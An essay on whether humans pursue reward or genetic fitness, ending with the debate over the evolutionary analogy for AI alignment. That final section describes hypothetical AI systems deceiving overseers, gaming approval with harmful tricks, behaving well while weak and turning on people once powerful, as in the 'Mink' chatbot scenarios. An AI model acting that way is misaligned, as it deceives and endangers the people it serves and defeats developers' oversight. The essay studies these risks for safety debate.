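The route test is a good way to separate the two senses because it lets us imagine offering people a lot of reward without their doing any of the things they usually do to get it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives its user any experience she likes, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves her back. Once inside, she won't know that the experiences are artificial. If people wanted only good experiences, they should agree to use it.

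Most people refuse to plug into the experience machine: 84% in one study and 71% in another, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. But their reasons were often beside the point. In the first study, about a third of those who refused doubted something the thought experiment assumes, such as whether the machine would work. Another 9% said that coming out every two years, as Nozick's original version required, would be depressing, which is a complaint about too little pleasure.

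People may also prefer to stay where they are. De Brigard (2010) tested this in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* by telling people they were already in such a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% chose reality when they knew nothing about their real life, 13% when their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when they were really a millionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concludes that a bias towards the status quo explains refusals to enter the machine better than a love of reality does, as does Weijers in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*.

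This is a serious objection to Nozick, who wanted to show that contact with reality is valuable in itself. It is a much weaker defence of the idea that people pursue total reward, because a person who turns down a lifetime of bliss because she is used to her present life is still turning down reward. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* includes the difficulty of giving up responsibility for loved ones among the factors that may mislead people. That difficulty is a distraction for a philosopher who asks only what is good for the machine's user, but it is relevant here because it is evidence about what people pursue.

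A hedonist could answer that people refuse the machine because past pleasures formed all their desires, including their desire for real friends. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein defended hedonism in roughly this way. But this defence concedes Turner's point, because a desire that pleasure produced can aim at something other than pleasure.

*Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* describes a machine that would give its user extreme pleasure for an abnormally long life, in deep space where nobody can interfere. Most people say they wouldn't use it. Pleasure and reward signals aren't the same thing, so an offer to stimulate the reward system directly would be a closer test of whether people maximise reward. Suppose a button would do this for the rest of a woman's life, but pressing it would kill her brother. Presumably she refuses. She might be avoiding guilt, so suppose the button also erases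 her memory of him. If she still refuses, no reward that she would get afterwards can explain her choice.

Even if she refuses because the thought of pressing the button is unpleasant to her now, that feeling is about her brother's death and not about her future rewards. Brian Tomasik suggests writing the goals of such a person as a weighted sum, for example her own happiness plus half the happiness of each child and each sibling. With those weights, she would refuse 10 units of happiness if her brother would lose 30 as a result, since 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −5. The sum includes her brother's actual happiness, whether or not she ever finds out about it.

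All of this concerns what people say about imaginary machines. What they do with real ones is more favourable to total reward.

### People who have pressed it

Some rats that could stimulate their own brains through electrodes by pressing a lever did so until they died of hunger or thirst. In a case published in 1986, a patient who could stimulate her own brain at home did so for entire days and neglected her family and her personal hygiene. By the time her family intervened, she had an open sore on her finger from adjusting the current. People addicted to drugs can also give up work, friends and children to get reward from a chemical.

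These cases show that reward can take over a life, whatever the person cared about before, but it does so after the person has experienced it. Suppose a learner assigns a value of 3 to a meal and 0 to an unfamiliar button that gives a reward of 10. It chooses the meal. If it presses the button once by accident and has a learning rate of 0.5, the button's value rises to 5, and from then on it chooses the button. A planner that aimed at reward would have chosen the button as soon as it learned what the button does. People know that heroin is rewarding, and most never try it. The dangers are a good reason not to, but people who aimed only at reward would presumably at least be tempted.

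Reward also seems to maintain wants after creating them. For example, a depressed woman who has always loved jazz might put on a record, feel nothing and turn it off, then stop trying after a few attempts. If learned goals were completely independent of reward, she would keep listening.

Addicts and self-stimulating patients may not have discovered what they really value. *Are wireheads happy?* argues that someone may enjoy time with her family more than a new phone but be more motivated to work for the phone. If she works overtime to buy it, that might be a "hijacking" of her preferences as much as a revelation of them. The evidence that dopamine affects wanting more than liking makes such hijacking plausible for drugs.

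Total reward therefore only partly passes the route test, because people adapt to a new route to reward once they have tried it, but often not before. On the mechanism test, the brain responds to each reward and to forecasts of later ones, but nobody has found anything in it that adds up rewards over a lifetime.

### Goals from other people

Inherited rewards explain hunger fairly directly, but they don't so easily explain why one child grows up to want to be a nun and another a chess champion. Much of the difference comes from other people, who supply both the idea of such a life and the praise for pursuing it. Children find approval rewarding, so ordinary learning can turn a neighbour's values into their own. The values people end up with also don't seem to depend on one particular set of rewards. Blind people can't get reward from the sight of a smile, but there is no obvious sign that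 they care less about others.

Goals that reach beyond one's own death are harder to explain. The writer who proposed the ancestral list argued that people pursue food, love and revenge because they get frequent feedback about them during their lives. Someone replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom cares about the enormous number of people who could live in the distant future, though he will never get feedback about them. The writer answered that people needed thousands of years of cultural change even to form the idea of a long future they might affect. This explains why no one had such a goal earlier, but not why anyone has it now. Perhaps a student who earns respect for following arguments to their conclusions comes to care about the conclusions, though this is a guess.

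Some of these goals pass the tests that total reward fails. Suppose an old man plants an oak for people who will live a century from now. If he learns that a road will cross the field after his death, he digs up the sapling and plants it somewhere else. He would presumably decline a pill that made him believe the oak was safe. His goal explains these choices better than his enjoyment of planting does. We can use the goal to predict his behaviour in new conditions, and the mechanism is ordinary planning with an idea of the future tree.

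Learned goals like this one can organise years of a life, and so can raising a child or finishing a book. They don't add up to one objective unless the person has a stable way of weighing them, and experience changes the weights. A woman may leave the city at thirty because she wants quiet and return at forty because she misses company. No fixed ranking of the two places explains both moves. A ranking that depended on her age and mood could, but we would need to know how her mood will change to predict where she will live at fifty.

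## How well human behaviour serves fitness today

We can ask how well human behaviour serves fitness without first settling what people want, because even a person with no single lifelong objective leaves some number of descendants. Several writers claim that humans are "misaligned with evolution", meaning that selection favoured fitness but people now pursue other things. The relevant evidence depends on whether we measure the number of humans alive, the number of descendants people leave compared with the number they could have left, or the choices people make when fitness conflicts with their other wishes.

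Fitness is relative, so falling birth rates alone don't show whether human behaviour serves fitness. If every couple in a country goes from four surviving children to two, each couple's relative fitness is still 1, and no gene variant becomes more common as a result. A low birth rate is evidence that people don't maximise fitness only if individual couples could have had more children who survived and had children of their own.

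### Falling birth rates

The United Nations estimates in *World Population Prospects 2024* that women now have 2.25 children on average, down from 3.31 in 1990. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself without migration, rather than exactly two, because some children die young and slightly more boys than girls are born. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fécondité mondiale* (2026), a news article based largely on UN estimates, 136 countries and territories are below that level, compared with four in 1950. The average is 0.76 children per woman in South Korea, 1.6 in the United States and still close to four in sub-Saharan Africa.

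The economists Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think that world fertility is probably already below replacement, and that the fall has been concentrated in poorer countries and among poorer and less educated women. Qazinform reports in *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* that they put world fertility in 2026 at no more than 2.19 and the replacement level at 2.20, a figure that reflects differences in death rates and sex ratios between countries. They admit that a gap of 0.01 is well within the measurement error, but fertility is clearly falling. In 2025 it was 0.87 in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia.

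A lack of money can't fully explain falling fertility. Singapore is one of the most prosperous countries in Asia, and its fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

Contraception can't be the whole explanation either, because it is much older than the decline. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* dates the first condom-like devices to at least 5,000 years ago, but gives no source. In the nineteenth century, Thomas Malthus's warning that population would outgrow the food supply encouraged many people to limit their families, though *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* notes that he had recommended only self-restraint. In most of Europe, the shift from more than five children per mother to fewer than three began in the later nineteenth century, according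 to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*. The contraceptive pill made small families easier to plan, but couples were already having them when it arrived in 1960.

One evolutionary explanation for falling fertility, which *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists as "adaptive lag", is that selection never shaped a wish for any particular family size. For most of human history, sex led to children often enough that desire for sex and affection for the baby were sufficient. Once people could have sex without reproducing, nothing else pushed the number of children up.

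### Fewer children, richer descendants

Animals usually have more young when they have more resources. In 1986 Daniel Vining pointed out that high-status families in modern societies don't have more children, and Liu and Lummaa (2013) describe this as the challenge that drew evolutionary biologists to the subject.

The puzzle of why richer people have fewer children may come partly from pooling people who live in different places. Suppose that in the countryside 80 poorer women have 4 children each and 20 richer women have 5, while in the city 20 poorer women have 1.5 on average and 80 richer women have 2. Richer women have more children in both places. But when the two groups are pooled, richer women average 2.6 children and poorer women 3.5, because most of the richer women live in the city, where women have fewer children. *Ecological variation in wealth–fertility relationships in Mongolia*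 (2024) warns that pooled samples can hide such a pattern. It reports a similar one among Mongolian women past childbearing age, whose reproductive fitness was lowest in the cities but increased with wealth in every region.

So people may still use some of their wealth to have more children, but that doesn't explain why city families are so small. A popular answer is that small families are good for fitness in the long run, because parents can feed and educate two children better than four. If each of the two then had five children and each of the four had only two, the parents with two children would have ten grandchildren and the parents with four would have eight.

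This trade-off did exist in some populations. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* presents evidence of it in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland, from church registers covering three generations. For modern families, the best test is probably a 2012 study by Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson of some 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and their descendants. According to the Royal Society's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012), people with few children had richer descendants for up to four generations, but also fewer of them. The economic benefit of a small family was largest for people who were already well off. Neither a small family nor a high social position led to descendants who had more children, so later generations did not make up for the smaller number at the start.

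In the example, the two well-educated children also have about two children each, so the smaller family ends up with four grandchildren and the larger one with eight. According to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, the researchers conclude that limiting family size can be a strategic choice that improves the economic success of one's children and grandchildren.

Four generations in a peaceful country might be too short a test. A wealthy family could be much more likely to survive a famine, and Sweden had none in this period. But for small families to have higher fitness in the long run, such disasters would have to be common enough, and the advantage of wealth large enough, to make up for having half as many descendants in the meantime.

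### Selection for wanting children

If people who want children have more of them, and pass on some of that wish through their genes, selection should gradually strengthen it. The speed depends on heritability, which *The Biodemography of Fertility* defines as the fraction of a trait's variance in a population that is due to additive genetic effects.

Estimates of how much genes influence the number of children people have vary widely. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* cites studies in which genes explain up to 40–50% of the variance in the number of children and the mother's age at first birth. It also warns that twin studies leave out people without siblings, who come from the small families researchers would want to include. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* prefers an estimate of about 15%, from a study of birth intervals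 that controlled carefully for outside influences. Genes might affect the ability to conceive, but *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds more support among researchers for an inherited disposition towards having children.

Animal breeders calculate the effect of selection with a simple formula, which the Institute for Family Studies explains in *Will evolution undo the demographic transition*. The change per generation is

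$R = h^2 S$,

where *h*² is the heritability and *S* is the difference between the average parent, counted once for each child, and the average of the whole population. Suppose half of all couples have one child and half have three. The average couple has two. But three quarters of the children grow up in the larger families, so a child's parents have 2.5 children on average and *S* is 0.5. With a heritability of 0.15, the next generation would want, and have, 0.075 more children per couple. With 0.5, it would be 0.25 more.

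If these rates held, a country at 1.5 children per woman would need roughly 70 to 240 years to get back to 2.1. But the world average fell by more than one child per woman in about 34 years, so changes in how people live can easily hide the effect of selection.

*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) adds heritable fertility to a forecast of world population. The UN's forecasters assume that fertility in countries with small families settles around a constant long-run level. In Collins and Page's model it rises instead, because children from large families make up a growing share of the population and partly share their parents' tendency to have more children. The model's weakness is that it implies fertility should already be rising in rich countries that shifted to small families long ago. *Fertility is going to go up* (Collins,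 2013) argued that a recent rise in developed countries might be the start of a broad return to above-replacement levels, but that return hasn't happened in the thirteen years since.

It also isn't guaranteed to happen eventually. Suppose women in a religious community have four children each, two of them daughters, and half the daughters leave and have smaller families, like their neighbours. That leaves an average of one daughter per woman, so the community stays the same size. If its women had three children each, it would shrink, even though its birth rate would be well above replacement. This is true whether children take after their parents because of genes or upbringing.

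### The sperm bank

People who think humans don't maximise fitness often cite sperm donation. A donor's biological child carries half his genes, as would one he raised himself, but somebody else pays for its food and education. The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, mentions a Dutch man who may have fathered 1,000 children through donation, and argues that no other reproductive strategy is nearly as effective. A man who cared only about his genetic contribution should therefore be desperate to donate.

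Few men donate sperm. Graham, Freeman and Jadva (2019), in *A comparison of the characteristics, motivations, preferences and expectations of men donating*, wrote to all 576 donors registered at the largest sperm bank in the United Kingdom. Even allowing for smaller banks and private arrangements, that is a tiny number for a country with more than ten million men of suitable age. Former donors in *Experiences and attitudes of Danish men who were sperm donors* gave reasons including easy money for a student, living near the clinic and wanting to help infertile couples.

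However, donating sperm offers men far less opportunity to have children than the Dutch case suggests. In 2016 European clinics reported 50,467 inseminations with donor sperm, which led to 6,249 births, according to *The influence of expanded carrier screening in assisted reproductive techniques*. If a million men had shared those births equally, each would have had 0.006 of a child that year. A man can have many children this way only while very few others try, so it can't be an opportunity that men in general are missing.

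Clinics also turn men away. *Coping with rejection as a sperm donor* reports interviews with Danish men whom a sperm bank had refused, and passing on their genes was one of the motives they described. Many legal systems restrict donation too. *Motivational stimuli to donate sperm among non-donor students* mentions limits on births per donor and growing restrictions on recruitment. In the United Kingdom, as *Online sperm donation* explains, children conceived from clinic donations made since 2005 can learn the donor's identity at 18. Some men would reasonably not want many such children to find them, although this wouldn't deter a pure fitness maximiser. Women have less to gain from donating, since each egg donation requires hormone treatment and a minor operation.

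These limits reduce how many children a man could have by donating sperm, but they don't explain why so few men try. Suppose a clinic accepts one applicant in ten, and each donor fathers the legal maximum of ten children. Applicants would then average one child each, about half an ordinary family, after filling in a form and attending some appointments. If many men badly wanted to donate, they would compete for the few places and offer to pay. *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that sperm banks pay the donors instead.

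We should expect this lack of interest in donating if selection shaped drives around cues in the ancestral environment. A donor doesn't meet a partner or hold a baby, so the procedure provides none of the cues that human drives respond to.

### Success by head count

Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Evolution Solved Alignment*, thinks that such examples miss the point. He proposes to score humans as a species. If an ordinary species of great ape counts as a mild success, he estimates that humans have done better by more than four orders of magnitude, or over 10,000 times. He gives no source, but the figure is plausible. There were about 8.2 billion people in 2024, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024), and there are perhaps 300,000 chimpanzees, which makes a ratio of about 27,000. (The comparison flatters us a little, because people have destroyed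 much of the chimpanzees' habitat.)

Cannell developed the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a written debate with TekhneMakre, the commenter who proposed genes A and B. He argues that for some 10,000 years humans have reshaped the world to suit their own goals. If those goals had been badly opposed to fitness, there would now be few humans or none, but there are billions. He doesn't think it counts against his argument that most people could have had more children, since many individuals fail to reproduce in most species and selection depends on such failures.

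TekhneMakre answered that technology is useful for almost any goal, so a large population may be a temporary side effect of people pursuing other things. This seems right about motives, since a species that cared only about comfort would also have invented farming and medicine and become numerous as a result. But the argument doesn't refute Cannell's score, which doesn't depend on why the population grew.

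By total number, humans are a great success so far. The UN expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, while Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about nine billion around 2056. Even if the population later fell to a tenth of its present size, people would outnumber today's chimpanzees by more than 2,000 to one. Cannell also argues that if intelligence often made species stop reproducing, we should find the ruins of clever species that died out. This argument is much weaker, because we would also find no ruins if no other species had ever become that clever.

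The AI researcher Katja Grace uses an even broader measure. In *Have we really forsaken natural selection*, she agrees that people this rich would have families of fifty children if they cared about spreading their genes. But she suggests that natural selection in the widest sense favours whatever continues to exist, and that humanity has a decent chance of lasting very long and perhaps spreading to other galaxies. Gwern objected in the comments that selection favours relative fitness even when it drives a group to extinction, and that the Price equation has no term for total existence. Grace allows that hers may not be the dictionary definition. It is so broad that it also counts rocks at the bottoms of mountains as successful, so meeting it reveals little about whether human behaviour still serves genetic fitness.

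### Share of the next generation

TekhneMakre judged success by a gene variant's share of the gene pool, the measure that selection follows. The billions of people Cannell cited are irrelevant on this measure, because shares can't all grow at once. Success depends on whether people leave as many descendants as they could, compared with others.

Most people in rich countries clearly don't maximize their fitness. A healthy couple with two children could usually raise a third, and there is no sign in the Swedish data that doing so would leave them with fewer grandchildren. The lost fitness is large by evolutionary standards. If a rare gene variant led its carriers to have three children where everyone else had two, it would spread from 1% of the population to more than a third in about ten generations, ignoring the complications of sexual inheritance.

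Judged by relative frequency, human behaviour serves fitness poorly today, and best among people who have large families for reasons other than spreading their genes. Some people do have as many children as they can, and others want more but are infertile or never find a partner. Having fewer children can also increase fitness, since a woman with twelve hungry children may end up with fewer grandchildren than a woman with six. But few parents in Stockholm or Singapore stop at two because a third child would endanger the others.

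### What people are trying to do

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, focuses mainly on motive and argues that people regularly trade fitness for other things. In his thought experiment, someone offers to remove your enjoyment of art and scenery and install a module that serves the same functions by calculation, such as finding you a safe place to live with plenty of food. The module accounts for longer-term consequences than your evolved tastes do. If you worry that losing your taste in art would make you less attractive, the person also adjusts your attractiveness to compensate. A fitness maximiser would accept at once, but Soares would refuse, and most people probably would too. Soares grants that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase fitness, because evolution would probably have produced it already.

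TekhneMakre also considers a future in which all of humanity consists of copies of oneself. Measured by genetic share, this is the best possible outcome, but TekhneMakre finds it revolting.

*A lot of people want kids* describes a treatment that would replace all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery and make the child immune to every illness. Many parents would be delighted. This is good evidence that they don't care about DNA as such, but weaker evidence that they don't care about fitness, because fitness doesn't depend on which molecule carries the inheritance.

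Cannell replies that some people do aim at something very close to fitness, such as nobles who worried about their bloodlines and men who go to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no money. TekhneMakre accepts the most extreme donors as examples but thinks there are very few of them. Powerful men are a better test than ordinary people because they had the means to have many more children. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, most tyrants in history didn't try to have thousands of children.

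So Soares's position is well supported as a claim about individual motives. It is easy to overstate, though, because most of what people pursue instead is still what selection made attractive. Dynomight listed seven goals that probably helped our ancestors to reproduce, and scored from 0 to 10 how strongly people still pursue each one. The scores included 9.5 for bodily needs, 10 for status, 6 for friends and family, 8 for finding a mate and 7 for parenting. The average of all seven was 8.2. Dynomight admits making up the numbers, and someone else could easily choose lower ones. But it is hard to dispute that people in a modern city still avoid hunger, seek friends and fall in love, even though their surroundings are almost nothing like the places where these drives evolved.

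Human behaviour looks less successful if fitness is divided into only two tasks, surviving and having children. Hardly anyone in rich countries dies before they are old enough to reproduce, but people there are having fewer children. Dynomight likewise thinks that selection did well at making people care about each goal, but that together the goals no longer lead to many descendants.

The wish for children is more robust than the birth rate suggests. Some couples go through years of difficult fertility treatment, and people freeze eggs and sperm for later. A commenter on dynomight's essay noticed that people accept some substitutes but not others. Most would gladly eat sweets without calories or have sex without conceiving, but find the idea of raising an artificial child, or taking a pill that produces the feelings of parenthood, horrible. Some birds, by contrast, neglect their own eggs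 to sit on a huge fake one. People who want a child seem to want a real one. But most want no more after one or two, even though a third or tenth child would add just as much to their fitness if it did equally well.

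## The argument from evolution to the goals of AI systems

Natural selection favoured fitness, yet people pursue other things. Couples who could raise a third child but don't want one are a standard example in a dispute about AI. Several researchers infer that AI systems may likewise pursue something other than what their developers trained them for. Some conclude only that training doesn't guarantee the intended goals, while others predict that AI systems much more capable than people would kill everyone.

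### Optimisers that produce optimisers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, supplied much of the vocabulary for this argument. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. This definition is close to the planning sense of "optimises".

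Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through settings of a network's parameters. It may find a network that also searches, for example by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best. In that case, Hubinger and colleagues call gradient descent the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below". "Mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

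The outer objective is the criterion training uses to select between networks, and the inner objective is the criterion the network uses to select between plans. Programmers specify only the outer objective. The inner objective is whatever happened to make the network do well in training. After training, only the inner objective affects what the network does, just as the finished taxi-fare model doesn't use its loss. "Inner alignment" means making the inner objective match the outer one, and "outer alignment" means making the outer objective match what the programmers intend.

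Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution, where selection is the base optimiser and a human brain is a mesa-optimiser. Plants only carry out responses that selection has favoured, whereas people plan, so they can do entirely new things, such as building computers. They can also do badly by the measure of fitness, for instance by deciding not to have children. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. They warn that it won't stand up to intense scrutiny, but later writers relied on it more heavily.

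### The sharp left turn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the human case in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. He argues that training hard on an exact loss function doesn't make a system pursue that loss function, and that this is what happened with humans, "the only case we know about". He also stresses that the failure came late. By his rough dates, farming began 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and even then human drives still promoted fitness. Contraception arrived near the end, during a burst of technology far too quick for selection to respond to.

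In the same year, Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* named the feared event the "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities start to work far outside the conditions of its training but its good behaviour doesn't carry over. The paper compares this to human evolution. Apes ate because they were hungry and couldn't reason about fitness. When their descendants became able to, they invented condoms and still didn't eat for the sake of fitness.

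Both writers explain why abilities should carry over better than goals. Yudkowsky argues that a false belief leads to failed predictions, which training can correct, whereas a wrong goal need not cause any failure in training. Soares adds that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and that nothing comparable moves a system's goals towards what its developers want.

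This is a good reason to expect that abilities can carry over to new situations when goals don't, but it doesn't show that the goals will fail. Someone who learned kindness among a few relatives may extend it to a sick stranger long before she knows any medicine. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, also presents the opposite case, that "alignment generalizes farther than capabilities". It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how independently AI systems will act and how closely people will supervise them. Byrnes himself is mostly pessimistic.

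### Sucralose and a chatbot called Mink

The fourth chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the argument for a general audience. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) recounts, human ancestors who looked for energy-rich food survived more often, but selection favoured a taste for sugar. Once people had enough control over their surroundings, they made sucralose, which satisfies the taste but provides no energy. An AI system that learned to win human approval might similarly discover that drugging people is the most reliable way to get it.

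The chapter also describes a fictional chatbot, Mink, whose makers train it to keep users chatting. Scott Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten describes four versions of what a vastly more capable Mink would do. In the simplest, it cages people and makes them chat with constant delight. With one minor complication, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills the human ones. With a modest complication, it seeks strings of nonsense that happen to activate its detector for engaging conversation, much as opioids activate the human reward system. In the last version, it prefers angry partners, for no reason anyone could have guessed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this outcome to the peacock's tail.

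### The premises

Together these works support an argument with seven steps:

1. Selection favoured human ancestors for their inclusive fitness.
2. It produced brains that plan for other things, such as sweet food and sex, which went together with fitness in the ancestral environment.
3. When people gained much more control over their surroundings, they found ways to get those things without adding to their fitness.
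4. Training resembles selection in the relevant respect, since it keeps whatever scores well on an outer objective and doesn't install that objective as the system's goal.
5. A trained system that plans will therefore probably pursue proxies for what its developers wanted.
6. A much more capable system will have options that never came up in training, and some of these will satisfy its proxies better than anything its developers wanted.
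7. If the system is powerful enough, its choice of those options will be disastrous for people.

The statements about humans are roughly right, with two qualifications. Selection doesn't always push in one direction, as the toxin-making bacteria show, and humans have become very numerous despite their indifference to fitness. Whether training resembles selection depends on the details of both. Someone who accepts the resemblance, and accepts that a system may learn a proxy, can still doubt that it usually will or that the result would be a disaster.

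### What the two sides agree on

Byrnes separated these possibilities in a discussion with Jacob Cannell, who regards human evolution as a success. The weakest claim is that a model trained with reward function X will not necessarily want X. Byrnes thought everyone accepts this claim and rejects the opposite extreme, that such a model can't possibly want X. Surely at least one person knows what inclusive fitness is and tries to maximise it, which is a counterexample to the extreme claim in the case of evolution.

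Cannell objected even to the weak claim. He argued that a Sumerian of 1000 BC who lived for the success of his children and kin was aiming at reproduction in any reasonable sense. That is true of the Sumerian, but one person who understands fitness and doesn't want it is enough to establish the weak claim, and there are many such people.

Byrnes left the probability blank in the next claim, that a model will fail catastrophically to achieve X if nobody makes a special effort to ensure that it wants X. He took Soares's estimate to be perhaps above 90%. He would not give his own without knowing which learning algorithm the developers use, and he expects that algorithm to differ so much from natural selection that human history won't help much.

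Byrnes also considered whether a system that wants Y, which isn't X but is closely related to it, will produce a lot of X. He thinks it sometimes might, but that in many cases it would fail spectacularly because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a good measure of something often becomes a bad one when people try hard to maximize it. Cannell agreed that the answer depends on the details, but correctly added that a forecast of humanity's extinction can't be evidence for itself.

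A similar exchange took place in the comments on Kaj Sotala's essay on fitness as a measure of selection. Sotala accepts a weak version of the argument, in which a system's behaviour may change by some unknown amount when its circumstances do. He rejects a strong version, in which the human record shows that an AI system's behaviour will by default change catastrophically. A commenter who defended the analogy replied that the weak version is the whole argument, and is sufficient. The weak version does seem to justify caution, since nobody should give great power to a system whose behaviour could change by an unknown amount, but it doesn't justify a confident prediction that everyone will die.

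### A sample of one

One observed failure is some evidence about how often such failures happen. Suppose someone starts by regarding every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, one failure in one trial raises the chance of failure next time from a half to two thirds, which is well short of 90%. The calculation assumes that human evolution and AI training are trials of the same kind, and that people decided what would count as failure before they saw the result. But everyone who cites human evolution knows how it turned out, and whether it counts as a failure depends on whether one looks at sperm banks or at the size of the population.

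*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, adds examples from selective breeding. The optimist points out that breeders wanted loyal dogs and got them, and expects that dogs bred for both intelligence and loyalty would stay roughly loyal even once they were cleverer than people. The pessimist counters that when experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate larvae instead of breeding less. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop, they got hens that bullied their neighbours into laying fewer.

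These examples suggest that the outcome depends on how carefully the breeder chooses the criterion, because selecting the hens that lay the most eggs can favour bullies, which do lay more than their neighbours. Yudkowsky would give these examples little weight because none of them produced a general intelligence, and he warns readers against critics who prefer other data to the one case that did. But if only that case counts, the sample is too small to support a high probability by itself.

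In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) prefer to compare AI training with a child's upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too, and in that case, they write, "You do get what you train for." The three are founders of the AI company Mechanize, so they have a stake in the answer.

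The critics also doubt that the human outcome was as unpredictable as the book claims. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* thinks that aliens who watched our ancestors could have predicted that civilised people would care about sex, sugar and fun, and not about the frequency of gene variants. Soares partly concedes this in a 2025 podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, saying that seeing people devour honeycomb might have hinted at a sweet tooth. The aliens could probably have predicted the sweet tooth, though not sucralose, and only if they had been looking for drives.

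### Old drives and new behaviour

Writers also disagree about whether people have changed enough to count as a warning about AI. Sotala thinks humans still have their ancestors' drives and mostly satisfy them in recognisable ways. On this view, someone who paints with acrylics has the same drive as someone who painted on cave walls.

The commenter answered that this holds only for drives closely tied to particular actions. Blinking is almost the same as the drive to blink. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are much more abstract, so each person has to work out how to act on them. For nearly all of history nobody could eradicate a disease, and many people saw disease as a punishment from the gods. Then, within a few generations, people learned to make vaccines, set up international bodies and wiped out smallpox. They were acting on the same drives by new means, though an observer might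 have thought that a new drive had appeared.

Sotala accepted the example and drew the opposite conclusion from it. If someone had told our distant ancestors about a magic that destroys a disease for ever, they would have understood at once why anyone would want it, and those who had lost children to the disease might have cheered. A warrior from a society that admired killing would find modern office life contemptible, but people today still understand his wish for respect and power, and they pursue both through sport or careers. Sotala thinks people would generally be happy with the result if an AI system carried its drives into new situations in this way.

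The two judge the change by different standards. Our ancestors might approve of the campaign against smallpox because they shared the drives behind it. By the standard of fitness, the continuity of those drives looks worse, because it also led to contraception. For AI developers, then, it matters less whether a system's drives persist than whether people shared those drives to begin with.

### Whether a small mismatch stays small

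Suppose an AI system considers some plans and picks the one people would approve of most. Approval reflects how good a plan is, except that one plan in a million is a harmful trick that would win more approval than any honest plan. If the system considers 10 plans, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a trick. If it considers 100,000, the chance is about 10%, and with 10 million it almost certainly finds a trick and chooses it. The system's goal and its mismatch with what people want are the same in all three cases.

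A mismatch without such extremes would do little harm. If approval never differed from a plan's real value by more than 2%, the system's choice would be at most about 4% worse than the best available plan, however many plans it considered. So the argument works only if there are rare options that score very high on the proxy and very low on what the developers wanted. Sucralose and heroin suggest that such options exist for human drives, and it would be surprising if none existed for the goals of AI systems.

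The example also supports the critics, because a system of middling ability falls for a trick in one case out of ten, and its developers would notice. Barnett and colleagues argue that AI will pass through many such intermediate stages. They compare AI at these stages to Microsoft, which nobody can easily shut down but which can't take over the world. Engineers made cars and planes safer by fixing what went wrong, and language models have become much easier to control in the same way, from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

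MIRI's list anticipates this reply. Some problems may appear only once a system is already dangerous, most clearly those that depend on a real opportunity to overpower its developers. A system might also deliberately behave well while it is weak. Gradual progress would then give developers plenty of practice with the mistakes that systems make openly, but less with the ones they have a reason to hide.

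### Developers who can look and correct

In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill accepts the evolutionary analogy as an illustration that people don't automatically get what they train for, but considers it a bad guide to how hard the problem is. He argues that evolution had no aim of producing creatures that would maximise fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas developers are trying to build AI systems that pursue the intended goals in unfamiliar situations. Developers can test a system in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it fail. They can also shape its behaviour in much finer detail, examine parts of its internals, and train against a desire for power, which evolution often rewarded. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he describes the risk of an AI takeover as high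 but not extremely high, giving 1% to 40% as an example.

Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had misstated the chapter's argument. On his reading, the book uses evolution only to show that the relationship between a training run and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. It then adds that some of the complications are hard to spot and hard to fix, and that others appear only after a system has reflected for a long time, corrected itself or built new systems. The book relies on these additional claims to conclude that nobody can remove all the complications with anything like today's understanding. Gillen argued that MacAskill's list compares evolution with the whole process of developing an AI system, whereas the analogy concerns a single training run.

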